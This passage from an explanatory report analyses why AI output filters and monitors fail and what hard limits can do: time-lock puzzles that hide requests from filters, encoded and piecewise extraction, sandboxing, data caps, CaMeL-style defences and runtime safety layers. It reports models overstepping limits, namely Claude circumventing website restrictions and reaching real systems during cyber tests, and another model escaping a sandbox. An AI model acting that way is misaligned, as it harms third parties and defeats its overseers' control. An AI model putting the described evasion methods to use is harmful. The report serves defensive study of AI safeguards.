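The advantage disappears when the harm comes from a message's content. Sending a message is an ordinary action, so a monitor that should stop only dangerous messages must classify each one before it is sent. If the policy on messages is undecidable, no monitor can enforce it exactly. But a second monitor may be able to act later. For example, if a message contains a command to open a valve, a monitor on the valve can block that movement without interpreting the message.

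### What the theorems leave open

The guard theorem doesn't strictly apply to real language models, because they stop at some maximum length and so are not full generators. A maximum length allows only finitely many possible outputs, so an exact guard exists in principle, if only as a table with a verdict for each output. Such a table would be useless in practice, because even short texts are far too numerous to list. A much shorter exact program may exist for a particular policy and length. Amer and colleagues prove only that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the exact guard for every length limit.

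Antivirus software is in a similar position. Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem doesn't strictly apply to them either. But Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship* that checking what a program will do is still hard in practice, especially when its author is trying to hide it.

The theorem also doesn't establish how often a guard will be wrong in ordinary use. A guard can misjudge infinitely many strings, yet those strings can be so rare that nobody ever encounters one. For any pattern of use, some finite collection of texts accounts for, say, more than 99.9% of outputs. A guard that has the right verdict for each of those texts and blocks everything else never lets a violation through, and it wrongly blocks fewer than one output in 1,000. Such a guard exists even for an undecidable policy, but someone has to work out the verdicts, and no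 single algorithm can do so for every collection of texts.

A low average error doesn't protect against someone who picks the outputs on purpose. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound for this case:

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the probability that a use comes from an attacker, σ is the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the least harm such an output causes. The bound assumes that no use has a negative loss, so it leaves out benefits.

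Suppose one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker, one attack in 1,000 succeeds, and each success causes at least $1 million of harm. The expected loss is then at least 0.00001 × 0.001 × $1,000,000, or one cent per use. A service with 100 million uses a day would face, on average, 1,000 attacks, one success and at least $1 million of harm every day. The guard's average error could still look very low, because it would fail in this way only once in 100 million uses.

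Operators have to estimate the three factors themselves, and σ is probably the hardest because it depends on how skilled and persistent the attackers are. The bug bounties and expert attacks on Anthropic's filters were attempts to measure something like it. The bound also holds for decidable policies if the guard is imperfect. Because the three factors multiply, an operator who can't improve the filter can reduce the product just as much by keeping attackers out or limiting the damage one bad output can do.

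### Encoded answers and harmless pieces

Glukhov and colleagues distinguish rules about the pattern of a text from rules about its meaning. They argue that a rule about meaning has to cover encoded text too. If a filter should block instructions for tax fraud, it should also block an encrypted copy that the recipient can decrypt.

A filter has to permit everything or nothing if the model can apply any reversible transformation a user describes, and the filter sees only the output and doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse. For any forbidden text and any harmless one of limited length, some reversible transformation swaps the two. A user could ask the model to apply it to the forbidden text, receive the harmless one, and convert it back. The filter can't rule this out, so it must block the harmless text too. The same argument applies to every other harmless text, so a filter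 that forbids one text has to block them all.

The encoding argument's result holds for outputs of limited length, where Amer and colleagues say an exact guard exists. The two results don't conflict, because Amer and colleagues start from a fixed set of forbidden strings, whereas in the encoding argument a string may be forbidden for one reader and harmless for another.

The argument overstates what real attacks can do. A transformation that turns a long recipe into "See you at noon" requires a key that already contains the recipe, so the user would learn nothing new from the model. A general-purpose cipher doesn't need such a key, but its output usually looks like gibberish. An operator could block whatever the filter can't read, though this would inconvenience some people with legitimate uses for encoded data.

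Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The language models of 2023 often made mistakes when they transformed text, though tools that run code could make up for this. The impossibility proof also doesn't cover filters that read the prompt alongside the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. But the instructions for an encoding can be a program, and the filter may not be able to tell what that program does without running it.

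Their argument from harmless pieces applies even to rules about form. A user can ask for parts of something dangerous in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, but many of its functions also occur in ordinary programs. A filter that checks each answer separately has no basis for blocking those functions.

Even a model that may answer only "yes" or "no" can convey any text, one bit per answer, so only a filter that permits a single answer is completely safe from this. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character text would take 8,000 answers, which would be slow and rather conspicuous.

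The attacker also has to know how the pieces fit together. Anyone can get the letters of the alphabet from a model, for example, but they only help someone who knows what to spell. So the argument is most worrying when the pieces are hard to make but easy to assemble. The exploits that Trajectory Labs pieced together from Claude Fable 5.1 and a weaker model were a similar case.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat the problem as one of computer security, using access controls and monitoring users, rather than expect a better classifier to solve it. This seems right for answers that are harmless on their own, because judging each answer more accurately wouldn't reveal what someone does with several of them.

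### Filters with less computing power than the model

None of these arguments covers how long a filter may take to reach its verdict. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) examine what a filter can do in a limited time, and their answer depends on cryptography.

Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. The best-known version starts from a number n = p × q, where p and q are large secret primes, and a random number r. The solution is

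r^(2^t) mod n

which is the remainder after squaring r t times and dividing by n. As far as anyone has shown publicly, a person who doesn't know p and q has to do the t squarings one after another, and extra processors don't help. The person who made the puzzle can use a shortcut, which is to replace the exponent 2^t by its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

Both routes give the same answer when p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 5, so that n = 33. Squaring r five times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. For the shortcut, 2⁵ = 32 leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 2 × 10 = 20, and 2¹² = 4,096 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. The shortcut saves no work with numbers this small, but if t is a billion, it replaces a billion squarings with a few thousand multiplications.

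Ball and colleagues use such puzzles to hide a harmful request in an innocent-looking prompt:

1. A program that writes innocent prompts makes random choices, which a string of random bits determines.
2. The attacker replaces those bits with a puzzle and a request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. Together they look like random bits.
3. The program turns them into a prompt that reads like any other.
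4. The model works back from the prompt to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. Blocking gibberish doesn't help, because the prompt isn't gibberish. Even a filter with far more time than the model will fail if the model and the attacker share a secret key, or if the model has a public key and only the model holds the matching secret key.

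The theorem on output filters is stronger in one respect, because it also covers filters that run for longer than the model. For any harmless model, it is possible to construct another whose outputs are harmful but look the same to every efficient filter. The weak point is the definition of harm. In the proof, an imaginary judge opens a puzzle hidden in the output and calls the output harmful because of what is inside. Opening the puzzle would take vastly longer than the model took to write it. A human recipient without the secret primes couldn't open it either, so the construction poorly represents an attacker asking for a recipe. It fits harms that become visible only when somebody acts on an output, such as a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of customer.

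Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, but they prove only that no efficient filter works for some models designed to find and obey hidden messages. They admit that these models are contrived and argue that security flaws have often looked contrived until someone used them. They cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain, in which thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw that had seemed theoretical.

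The reply is somewhat persuasive if an operator has reason to distrust the model, for instance because someone may have tampered with its training. For a model that nobody built to decode hidden messages, the theorems don't estimate how often a filter will fail. They also don't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, though the operator would need some reason to trust that filter.

### The 2026 results in cryptography

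Almost all of these theorems assume that certain computations are hard, and in the autumn of 2026 AI systems overturned several beliefs of this kind. The one most in the news was the exponential time hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain form. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs a time of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0, where n is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI refuted it in October with an algorithm whose running time is roughly

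2^O(n log log n / √log n)

Ball and colleagues don't rely on this hypothesis. Besides time-lock puzzles, they need one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and public-key encryption. Both require only that breaking them takes longer than any polynomial in the size of the problem, such as n² or n¹⁰, and the new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time. If we set the unstated constant in its exponent to 1 and take logarithms to base 2, the algorithm saves no time at 65,536 variables, because log log n and √log n are then both 4. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, however, would rule out both one-way functions and public-key encryption.

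Time-lock puzzles can also rest on learning with errors, the problem of recovering secret numbers from many equations that each contain a small random error. This problem belongs to lattice cryptography, where Anthropic announced new results in November. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a review group of cryptographers, describes a quantum attack on versions of the problem with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better attack by quantum or ordinary computers on the unstructured ones. Some of its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Puzzles based on the unstructured problem therefore look about as secure as before.

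The squaring puzzle's security is less certain. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected systems, but said that the American post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. So the problem is presumably in older systems, which include RSA. The squaring puzzle uses the same kind of number as RSA, and anyone who could quickly find p and q could use the shortcut to open it. The proofs would then need puzzles based on lattices, which Ball and colleagues already mention as an alternative because a large quantum computer would also break the squaring puzzle.

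A day before that statement, one of their co-authors, Goldwasser (2026), wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the evidence so far did not show the mathematical foundations of digital security crumbling. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the cryptographers' review of the lattice results supports the same conclusion.

Faster algorithms can't affect the theorems on guards and monitors, because no algorithm, however fast, can correctly decide an undecidable policy. If one of the cryptographic assumptions did fail, one proof that a working filter is impossible would no longer hold, but that wouldn't give anyone a working filter.

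## Which limits on an AI system hold whatever the model outputs?

A filter has to work out what a text means, and for many policies no filter can do this without mistakes. Operators can avoid the problem with a hard limit, which applies without judging the meaning of the output. If the software around a model closes a network connection, for example, the connection stays closed whether the model writes a poem or a cyberattack. Five kinds of hard limit come fairly close to a steel rail:

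| Hard limit | What it fixes | What it must observe | What it is blind to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted grammar | The form of the output | Every token before the model emits it | Whether a valid output is true or harmful |
| Closed list of tools | Which tools an agent can use | Every tool call | The purpose of a permitted call |
| Withheld credentials | Which secrets an agent can reveal | Every request that needs the secret | Misuse through permitted requests |
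| Network isolation | Which computers an agent can reach | The destination of every connection | What travels along an open route |
| Data cap | How much data can leave, or how fast | The number of bytes on every route | What the bytes contain |

All five limits work outside the model's weights. Ansari found that retraining a model can remove its built-in controls but leave controls on the surrounding platform in place. Like filters, however, these limits don't constrain whoever runs the platform.

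### Output restricted to a grammar

A formal grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid, for example as commands to a program. In constrained decoding, software uses the grammar at each step to find the tokens that could validly continue the text. It gives all other tokens a probability of zero and scales up the rest. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v and A is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of each permitted token is

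q(v) = p(v) / (sum of p(w) over all tokens w in A)

Suppose the grammar permits only "read" or "list", and the model gives "delete" a probability of 0.97, "read" 0.02 and "list" 0.01. The software will pick "read" two thirds of the time and "list" one third. It will never pick "delete", however high its probability. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that these probabilities depend only on which strings are valid, not on how a programmer writes the rules.

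According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), every completed output is valid if the software applies the grammar exactly. This doesn't guarantee what the output means or that it will ever end. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that a model can follow the rules of JSON, a common format for structured data, while producing blank space forever. An operator therefore also needs a length limit.

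A grammar restrains a model more when it leaves fewer choices. *Decode-Time Grammars* measures the remaining choice by adding up log₂ of the number of permitted tokens at each step. A fixed string scores 0, a single choice among eight tokens scores 3, and a hundred tokens of free text from a vocabulary of 50,000 score about 1,560. The paper uses the measure to compare grammars, not to rate their security, but it suggests that one free-text field can undo most of the restriction.

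Constrained decoding also changes how often the model produces each valid output. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model writes five digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The grammar permits 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. If the software discarded invalid strings and tried again, each of the 17 valid strings would have a probability of 1/17. With constrained decoding, the model still starts with 0 half the time, and after that only zeros are valid, so it produces 00000 half the time.

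The distortion is larger when the model would otherwise write something else. A model about to write "The answer is 14." gives very little probability to the opening bracket of a JSON record. In a toy example from *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), only about 1% of the vocabulary was permitted, and the total probability of the permitted tokens was near zero early in the output. If their total probability is 0.01, the software multiplies each one's probability by 100, so very slight preferences among them decide the output. This could be a safety problem. If a grammar contains only commands, a model that would have refused has to issue one anyway, so a grammar for an agent should probably include a way to decline.

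### Permitted tools and withheld credentials

The software that carries out an agent's tool calls can refuse every tool that isn't on a fixed list. An agent that plans trips might have tools to search for flights and read a calendar, but none to make payments. If the model requests a payment anyway, the software refuses the request, whatever led the model to make it.

Operators can list forbidden actions instead, but such lists miss far more dangerous actions. Yang's 174 rules missed more than half of those in an unfamiliar field, and a cruder list of 50 patterns missed 86% across all three collections. These lists let through any action that nobody foresaw, which a closed list of tools would stop.

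A closed list of tools achieves little if one of them can do almost anything, such as run any program. Narrow tools can also be dangerous in combination. A tool that reads private files and a tool that sends messages may each be acceptable alone, but an agent with both can leak a file. The operator can also restrict each call, for example by permitting messages only to colleagues or payments only up to $100. These restrictions limit what an attacker can do, but the actions they still allow may be enough to cause harm.

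A credential is a password, key or other secret that proves a program may use a service. If an agent holds one, a prompt injection might trick it into revealing the credential, which an attacker could then use from anywhere. Operators can prevent this by keeping the credential in a separate program. The agent sends its request to that program, which checks the destination, adds the credential and passes the request on. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside organisations running cyber tests on unreleased models to keep the keys to its models outside the test environment.

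An agent can't reveal a secret it never received, but it can still use the secret through the separate program. If the secret is a credential that allows deleting a database, the agent can delete the database. The operator therefore has to restrict the credential itself, for instance to reading a single folder.

### Closed routes and capped routes

An operator can also run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Anthropic's guidance for cyber tests calls for a sandbox with no internet access and only one outside connection, to the model's own service. The company has also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so someone has to open each permitted route.

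Network isolation software allows or blocks a connection based on its destination, not its contents. No model output can open a blocked route, but the software gives no protection on routes it allows. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where a prompt injection can still get the agent to send confidential data in a plausible message.

An operator can limit how much data passes along a route that has to stay open. In 2025 Anthropic included such a cap among its protections for model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without Anthropic's filters. The weights are a very large file, so the cap makes them harder to copy.

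The time needed to move a file of S bytes at R bits per second is

t = 8S / R

because a byte has eight bits. If the weights take up a terabyte (10¹² bytes) and the cap is 10 megabits per second (10⁷ bits per second), the transfer takes 8 × 10¹² / 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. Ordinary answers hardly notice the cap. At roughly four bytes per token, it leaves room for about 300,000 tokens a second. A thief who tried to hide among those answers by using only 1% of the capacity would need two and a half years.

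However, one kilobyte of secret data, enough for a password, an encryption key or a short set of dangerous instructions, can leave in less than a thousandth of a second. The cap protects the weights because they are so large, but it gives almost no protection to anything small.

Even for the weights, a cap on speed only delays the theft, so staff have to notice it within nine days. A thief who had four such connections, or who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, would need just over two days. A cap on total volume is closer to a steel barrier because it works whether or not anyone is watching. If software closes the connection for good after one gigabyte, at most a thousandth of the weights can leave. But a service that runs for months would eventually reach any fixed total, so its operator would have to reset the count, and a thief could take another gigabyte after each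 reset.

### A plan that untrusted text can't rewrite

Many agents can't work in isolation because they have to read emails and web pages from strangers, any of which may contain a prompt injection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes a system called CaMeL that keeps this untrusted text separate from the user's instructions.

CaMeL, which comes from Google DeepMind, builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two language models. A privileged model decides what to do but doesn't read untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which an agent has to find Bob's email address in a team's messages and tell him about a meeting:

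1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of the language Python. The program fetches the messages, gets Bob's address from them and sends him the news.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and labels them with their source and with who may read them.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to the quarantined model, which has to return an email address and nothing else.
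4. The interpreter stores the address with a label that shows it came from untrusted text.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small hand-written function that checks the tool, the message, the address and their labels. The policy either allows the call or refuses it.

Suppose an attacker posts a message telling the agent to delete the team's files. The message may fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return an address. The program has no step that deletes anything, so the system doesn't have to recognise the message as an attack to prevent the deletion.

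The attacker could still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. Only the policy can stop the program from sending a message to that address, perhaps by rejecting any address that came from untrusted text. But that rule would also block the legitimate message to Bob unless the user confirmed his address.

### What CaMeL costs and what it misses

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday jobs such as banking and travel booking while attackers plant instructions in what the agents read. The agent completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. That drop of seven percentage points seems modest for a defence that doesn't depend on spotting attacks.

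Later tests show that much depends on the policies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) used attacks that plant false data instead of instructions, and compared three versions of CaMeL with an undefended agent:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Two separate models, no tracking of data | 25.0% |
| The same, with policies on where data comes from | 23.1% |
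| The same, with policies that also cover indirect influence | 0% |

Influence is indirect when, for example, untrusted text determines which branch of the program runs, even though none of the text goes into a tool call. The strictest version stopped every attack, but according to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real settings.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found a harsher trade-off. Without policy checks, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded against one of the models. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

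Two further injections succeeded without policy checks because of how the privileged model wrote its plan. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with an instruction for each tool and used the file's contents to choose among them, which let the attacker's text control the agent again. The protection from separating the two models therefore depends partly on the plan, whereas the policy check applies to any plan.

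The share of tasks that agents complete under these defences also varies with the model. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, with five models. In most combinations, attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time, but the agents completed only about 26% to 67% of tasks when not under attack. Without any defence, one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, completed 63% of tasks, and 35% to 50% of attacks on it succeeded, depending on the kind. These tests used three of AgentDojo's task groups and different models from the original tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable with CaMeL's 77%.

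Some attacks would succeed even with good policies. If a user asks an agent to pay whatever a document says, and an attacker has altered the document, the user has in effect authorised the payment. CaMeL's developers exclude this case from the threats they try to stop. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independently built systems were left with the same few failures, including this one, and interprets them as a limit on what any defence can achieve by tracking where information comes from.

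### Checking the whole plan first

CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't enforce rules about a whole task, such as a rule that staff must eventually resolve or escalate every security incident. No single call breaks that rule, so CaMeL has none to refuse. CaMeL may also run most of a long plan before it reaches a forbidden step, which wastes the earlier work.

Nikolaou and colleagues address both problems by checking the plan before any tool runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts the privileged model's program into a finite set of states, one for each point the program can reach, with links for the possible next steps. Standard software called a model checker then tests whether every path through these states obeys the rules. For example, a rule might allow an agent to disconnect a computer from the network only after the incident team has approved it. If a path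 breaks a rule, the checker returns that path, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. This continues until a plan passes or the system reaches its repair limit.

CaMeLoT avoids the halting problem by restricting the loops a plan can contain and checking a simplified model of the plan, in which any loop might stop or continue after each round. The model includes some runs that could never happen, so the checker rejects some safe plans, but this simplification doesn't hide violations.

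The result depends on the rules and labels being right. Experts can write the rules by hand, or CaMeLoT can use a language model to derive some of them from the user's request. Ordinary software then checks that each derived rule is well formed and refers to real tools, but a rule can pass these checks and still not match what the user wanted. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, can only be checked when the program runs.

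### What all these limits depend on

In practice, hard limits depend on the same conditions as the exact monitors in Amer and colleagues' theorem, and also on the enforcing software working as intended. Incidents in 2026 showed how each condition can fail.

A limit has to cover every route to the thing it protects. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude's actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases, Claude couldn't finish its task as instructed and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, it reached data that a site had put behind a token or a fee, and it got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Each restriction blocked one route to the data but left another open, so an agent that kept trying could get past it.

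Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), even though it judged the real-world impact to be minimal. This closes every web route, including any that nobody has thought of.

A route can also be open without the operator's knowledge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cyber tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second statement may be false. The new wording is still an instruction and cannot block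 access, and Anthropic also asks testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access in its tests, which was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute has since ended the practice.

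The enforcing software also has to check each action before it takes effect, because reviewing records afterwards can find damage but can't prevent it. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had mostly reviewed samples of the records afterwards. One of the four cyber incidents happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. It then searched about 481 million records, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case of similar severity.

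Anthropic has since added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and blocks the action before the tool runs. This meets the condition on timing, but unlike a closed route, it depends on the classifier recognising the escape attempt.

Someone must also be able to name the forbidden actions in advance. That is easy for "connect to any outside computer" and much harder for "submit a form that you shouldn't submit", which is roughly what Claude did in another group of the October cases. Submitting a form is an ordinary action that is harmful only for some forms and some reasons. An operator can forbid all forms or list the permitted websites, but no list of actions captures the rule against submitting forms that Claude shouldn't. Anthropic's guidance is for testers to state which targets and actions are in scope, which at least gives a monitor something definite to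 check.

Finally, the enforcing software must have no flaws that the model can exploit. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a sealed sandbox during an evaluation by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests and found no model that had broken out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find configuration errors that models had exploited, though none led to outside systems being compromised. The company has moved its riskiest cyber tests to stronger isolation. It also asks testers to have the model try to escape before an evaluation begins, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

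A capable model can try to get past a hard limit by exploiting flaws in the software that enforces it, much as a driver with a spanner can attack a steel rail's bolts, so the limit is only as strong as that software. But the software can be small and fixed, and engineers can repair a flaw once they find it, without having to anticipate every way to phrase a request.

### The abilities that limits remove

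Every hard limit removes some ability that the agent may need. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on tasks in shopping, software development and daily life in which the agent's next step can depend on what it finds along the way, such as a one-time code that arrives by email. The agents often stopped at such points to ask the user for confirmation, so they completed far fewer tasks. A plan written before the agent has read anything works poorly for these tasks. If an operator loosens the limits until the agent can do everything again, little protection remains.

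Few tasks need every ability at once, so operators can set different limits for different tasks. An agent that summarises confidential files can work without internet access, and one that searches the web can work without the files, so neither can send the files to a stranger. Anthropic resumed its cyber tests after tightening the isolation, so at least some of that work didn't need the open internet. Better designs may also reduce how much the limits hinder agents. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports near-perfect security for a system called Randori, which completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent.

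This reply is convincing for narrow jobs but less so for a general assistant that must read private files, handle messages from strangers and write to people outside the company. Closing any of those routes would prevent it from doing part of its job. Its operator can ask a person to approve risky actions, which slows the work, or go back to software that tries to recognise those actions. For cyber tests that do need the internet, Anthropic says it will work with outside testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves the agreed scope.

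## How do engineers put a fixed limit around a learned controller of a machine?

Hard limits work by removing abilities, and a machine that has to move can't lose very many. Locking a factory truck's motor would keep it from hitting anyone, but would also keep it from making deliveries. Engineers usually can't prove that a trained program will drive the truck well in every situation. One solution is to put a much simpler program, called a safety layer, between the driving program and the motor and brakes. The safety layer overrides the driving program only when the truck gets close to a position and speed from which it could no longer stop in time.

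### A simple controller behind a complicated one

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an early version of this idea, the Simplex architecture. A complicated controller normally runs the machine. It performs well, but nobody has verified it. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can prove that it keeps the machine safe within a known range of conditions. A switch monitors the machine and hands control to the simple controller before the machine leaves that range. The safety proof covers only the switch and the simple controller, so it holds even if the complicated controller has errors. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the same pattern, which roboticists now call runtime assurance.

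*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) describes a similar layer for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The layer, called a shield, can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or let it choose freely and replace its choice only if it is unsafe.

One example is a controller for a water tank. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tank holds 100 litres, and that its valve, once open, stays open for three seconds and lets in up to 2 litres a second. Opening the valve at 95 litres does no harm at that moment, but the tank may overflow before the valve closes. The shield therefore has to forbid opening it above 94 litres.

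To find such rules, software needs a model of the environment's possible states and the chance that each action leads from one to another. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates this model automatically for small grid worlds and computes the shield once, before training. In one of these worlds an opponent chases the agent, and the tool computes the shield as if the opponent always makes the move that is worst for the agent. Shields can also work when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), only the shielded agents never broke the safety rules. But these worlds are simulated, and their designers wrote the rules that the shields rely on.

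### A truck five metres from a wall

Engineers can define a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is positive when the machine is safe with some margin, zero at the edge of safety and negative when it is unsafe. The safe set is every state with h(x) ≥ 0. Engineers use a function because they can't list every state when quantities such as a truck's position and speed vary continuously.

Suppose a truck is 5 metres from a wall and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. At speed v it needs v²/(2 × 2) = v²/4 metres to stop. If d is the distance to the wall, a natural choice is

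h(x) = d − v²/4

which is the distance that would be left over if the truck braked fully now. With d = 5, h reaches zero at v = √20, or about 4.5 metres per second. If the brakes respond only after half a second, the truck first covers another 0.5v metres. The limit is then the solution of 0.5v + v²/4 = 5, which is about 3.6 metres per second. A half-second delay therefore lowers the safe speed by a fifth.

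The safety layer could wait until h reached zero and then brake as hard as possible. A control barrier function makes the intervention more gradual by limiting how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

Here α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The closer the truck gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. If the condition always holds, h shrinks no faster than e^(−αt), so it never drops below zero. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the general definition, in which other increasing functions of h can replace αh. The definition also requires that in every safe state, some available action satisfies the condition. For the truck, full braking always satisfies it, because it leaves h unchanged.

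If u is the truck's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − uv/2. With α = 1 per second and no delay, the condition becomes u ≤ 2(h/v − 1), which gives these limits at 5 metres from the wall:

| Speed (m/s) | h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | +2.0 |
| 3 | 2.75 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.5 |
| 4.47 | 0 | −2.0 |

The layer passes on any command that stays within the limit and replaces any other command with the nearest one that does. If the learned controller outputs a command for an acceleration of 1 at a speed of 3 metres per second, the layer makes the truck brake gently instead. With α = 2, the layer would allow the same command but would have to brake harder later.

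### What the layer needs from the driver

This layer is an active safeguard because it has to measure distance and speed and then operate the brakes, so it can fail in ways that a steel rail can't. If the floor is wet and the truck can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, a truck that starts braking from 4.5 metres per second will hit the wall at about 3.2 metres per second.

But the formula doesn't depend on the learned controller, so the limit is the same whether that controller is well trained, badly trained or steering the truck at the wall. The layer can therefore be a non-cooperative barrier even though it isn't passive, but only if the controller can't tamper with the sensors, the brakes or the layer's own software. If the controller can also change how the truck moves, for instance by picking up a heavy load, engineers have to calculate the limit for the heaviest load they permit,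 much as a manufacturer rates a rail for a maximum weight.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used a layer of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to stop pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that such crashes account for 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. They can happen when a pilot is distracted or disoriented, or faints during a hard turn.

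Auto GCAS combines navigation data with a stored map of the terrain. An engineer explained to Air & Space Forces Magazine that it builds a profile of the highest points ahead and continually recalculates the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now. When that path would touch the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. In terms of the truck example, h is the clearance between the recovery path and the ground. The system acts only when this clearance is almost gone, so pilots can still fly low on purpose.

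The test programme ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the true failure rate was probably below about 0.2%. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division still gave those figures as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system.

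Other counts differ slightly, because each save is a judgement that a crash would otherwise have happened. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reports that the Air Force Safety Center also counts three F-22s, in 2016, 2020 and 2021. Lockheed Martin accepts only the 2020 case, according to the EurAsian Times. These counts leave out crashes the system failed to prevent, so they don't give a success rate. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions, but that figure is an estimate by one of the system's developers.

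Auto GCAS guards a human pilot, but it would work the same way with a learned program because it needs nothing from whoever or whatever is flying. It saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness during a training flight. But it has an override, so it would not stop a pilot determined to crash. An engineer who put a similar system around a learned controller could leave the override out.

### Four requirements

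Engineers can build a layer like this only if they can measure the machine's state, predict its motion, define the unsafe region and give the machine something safe to do instead. Text meets some of these requirements much better than others:

| Requirement | Factory truck | F-16 | Answer from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable state | Distance and speed | Position, speed and attitude | The text and activations, but not the reader's intentions |
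| Known model of motion | Braking distance | Aircraft performance | The model's own calculations, but not the reader's response |
| Definable unsafe region | The wall | The terrain | Usually only labelled examples |
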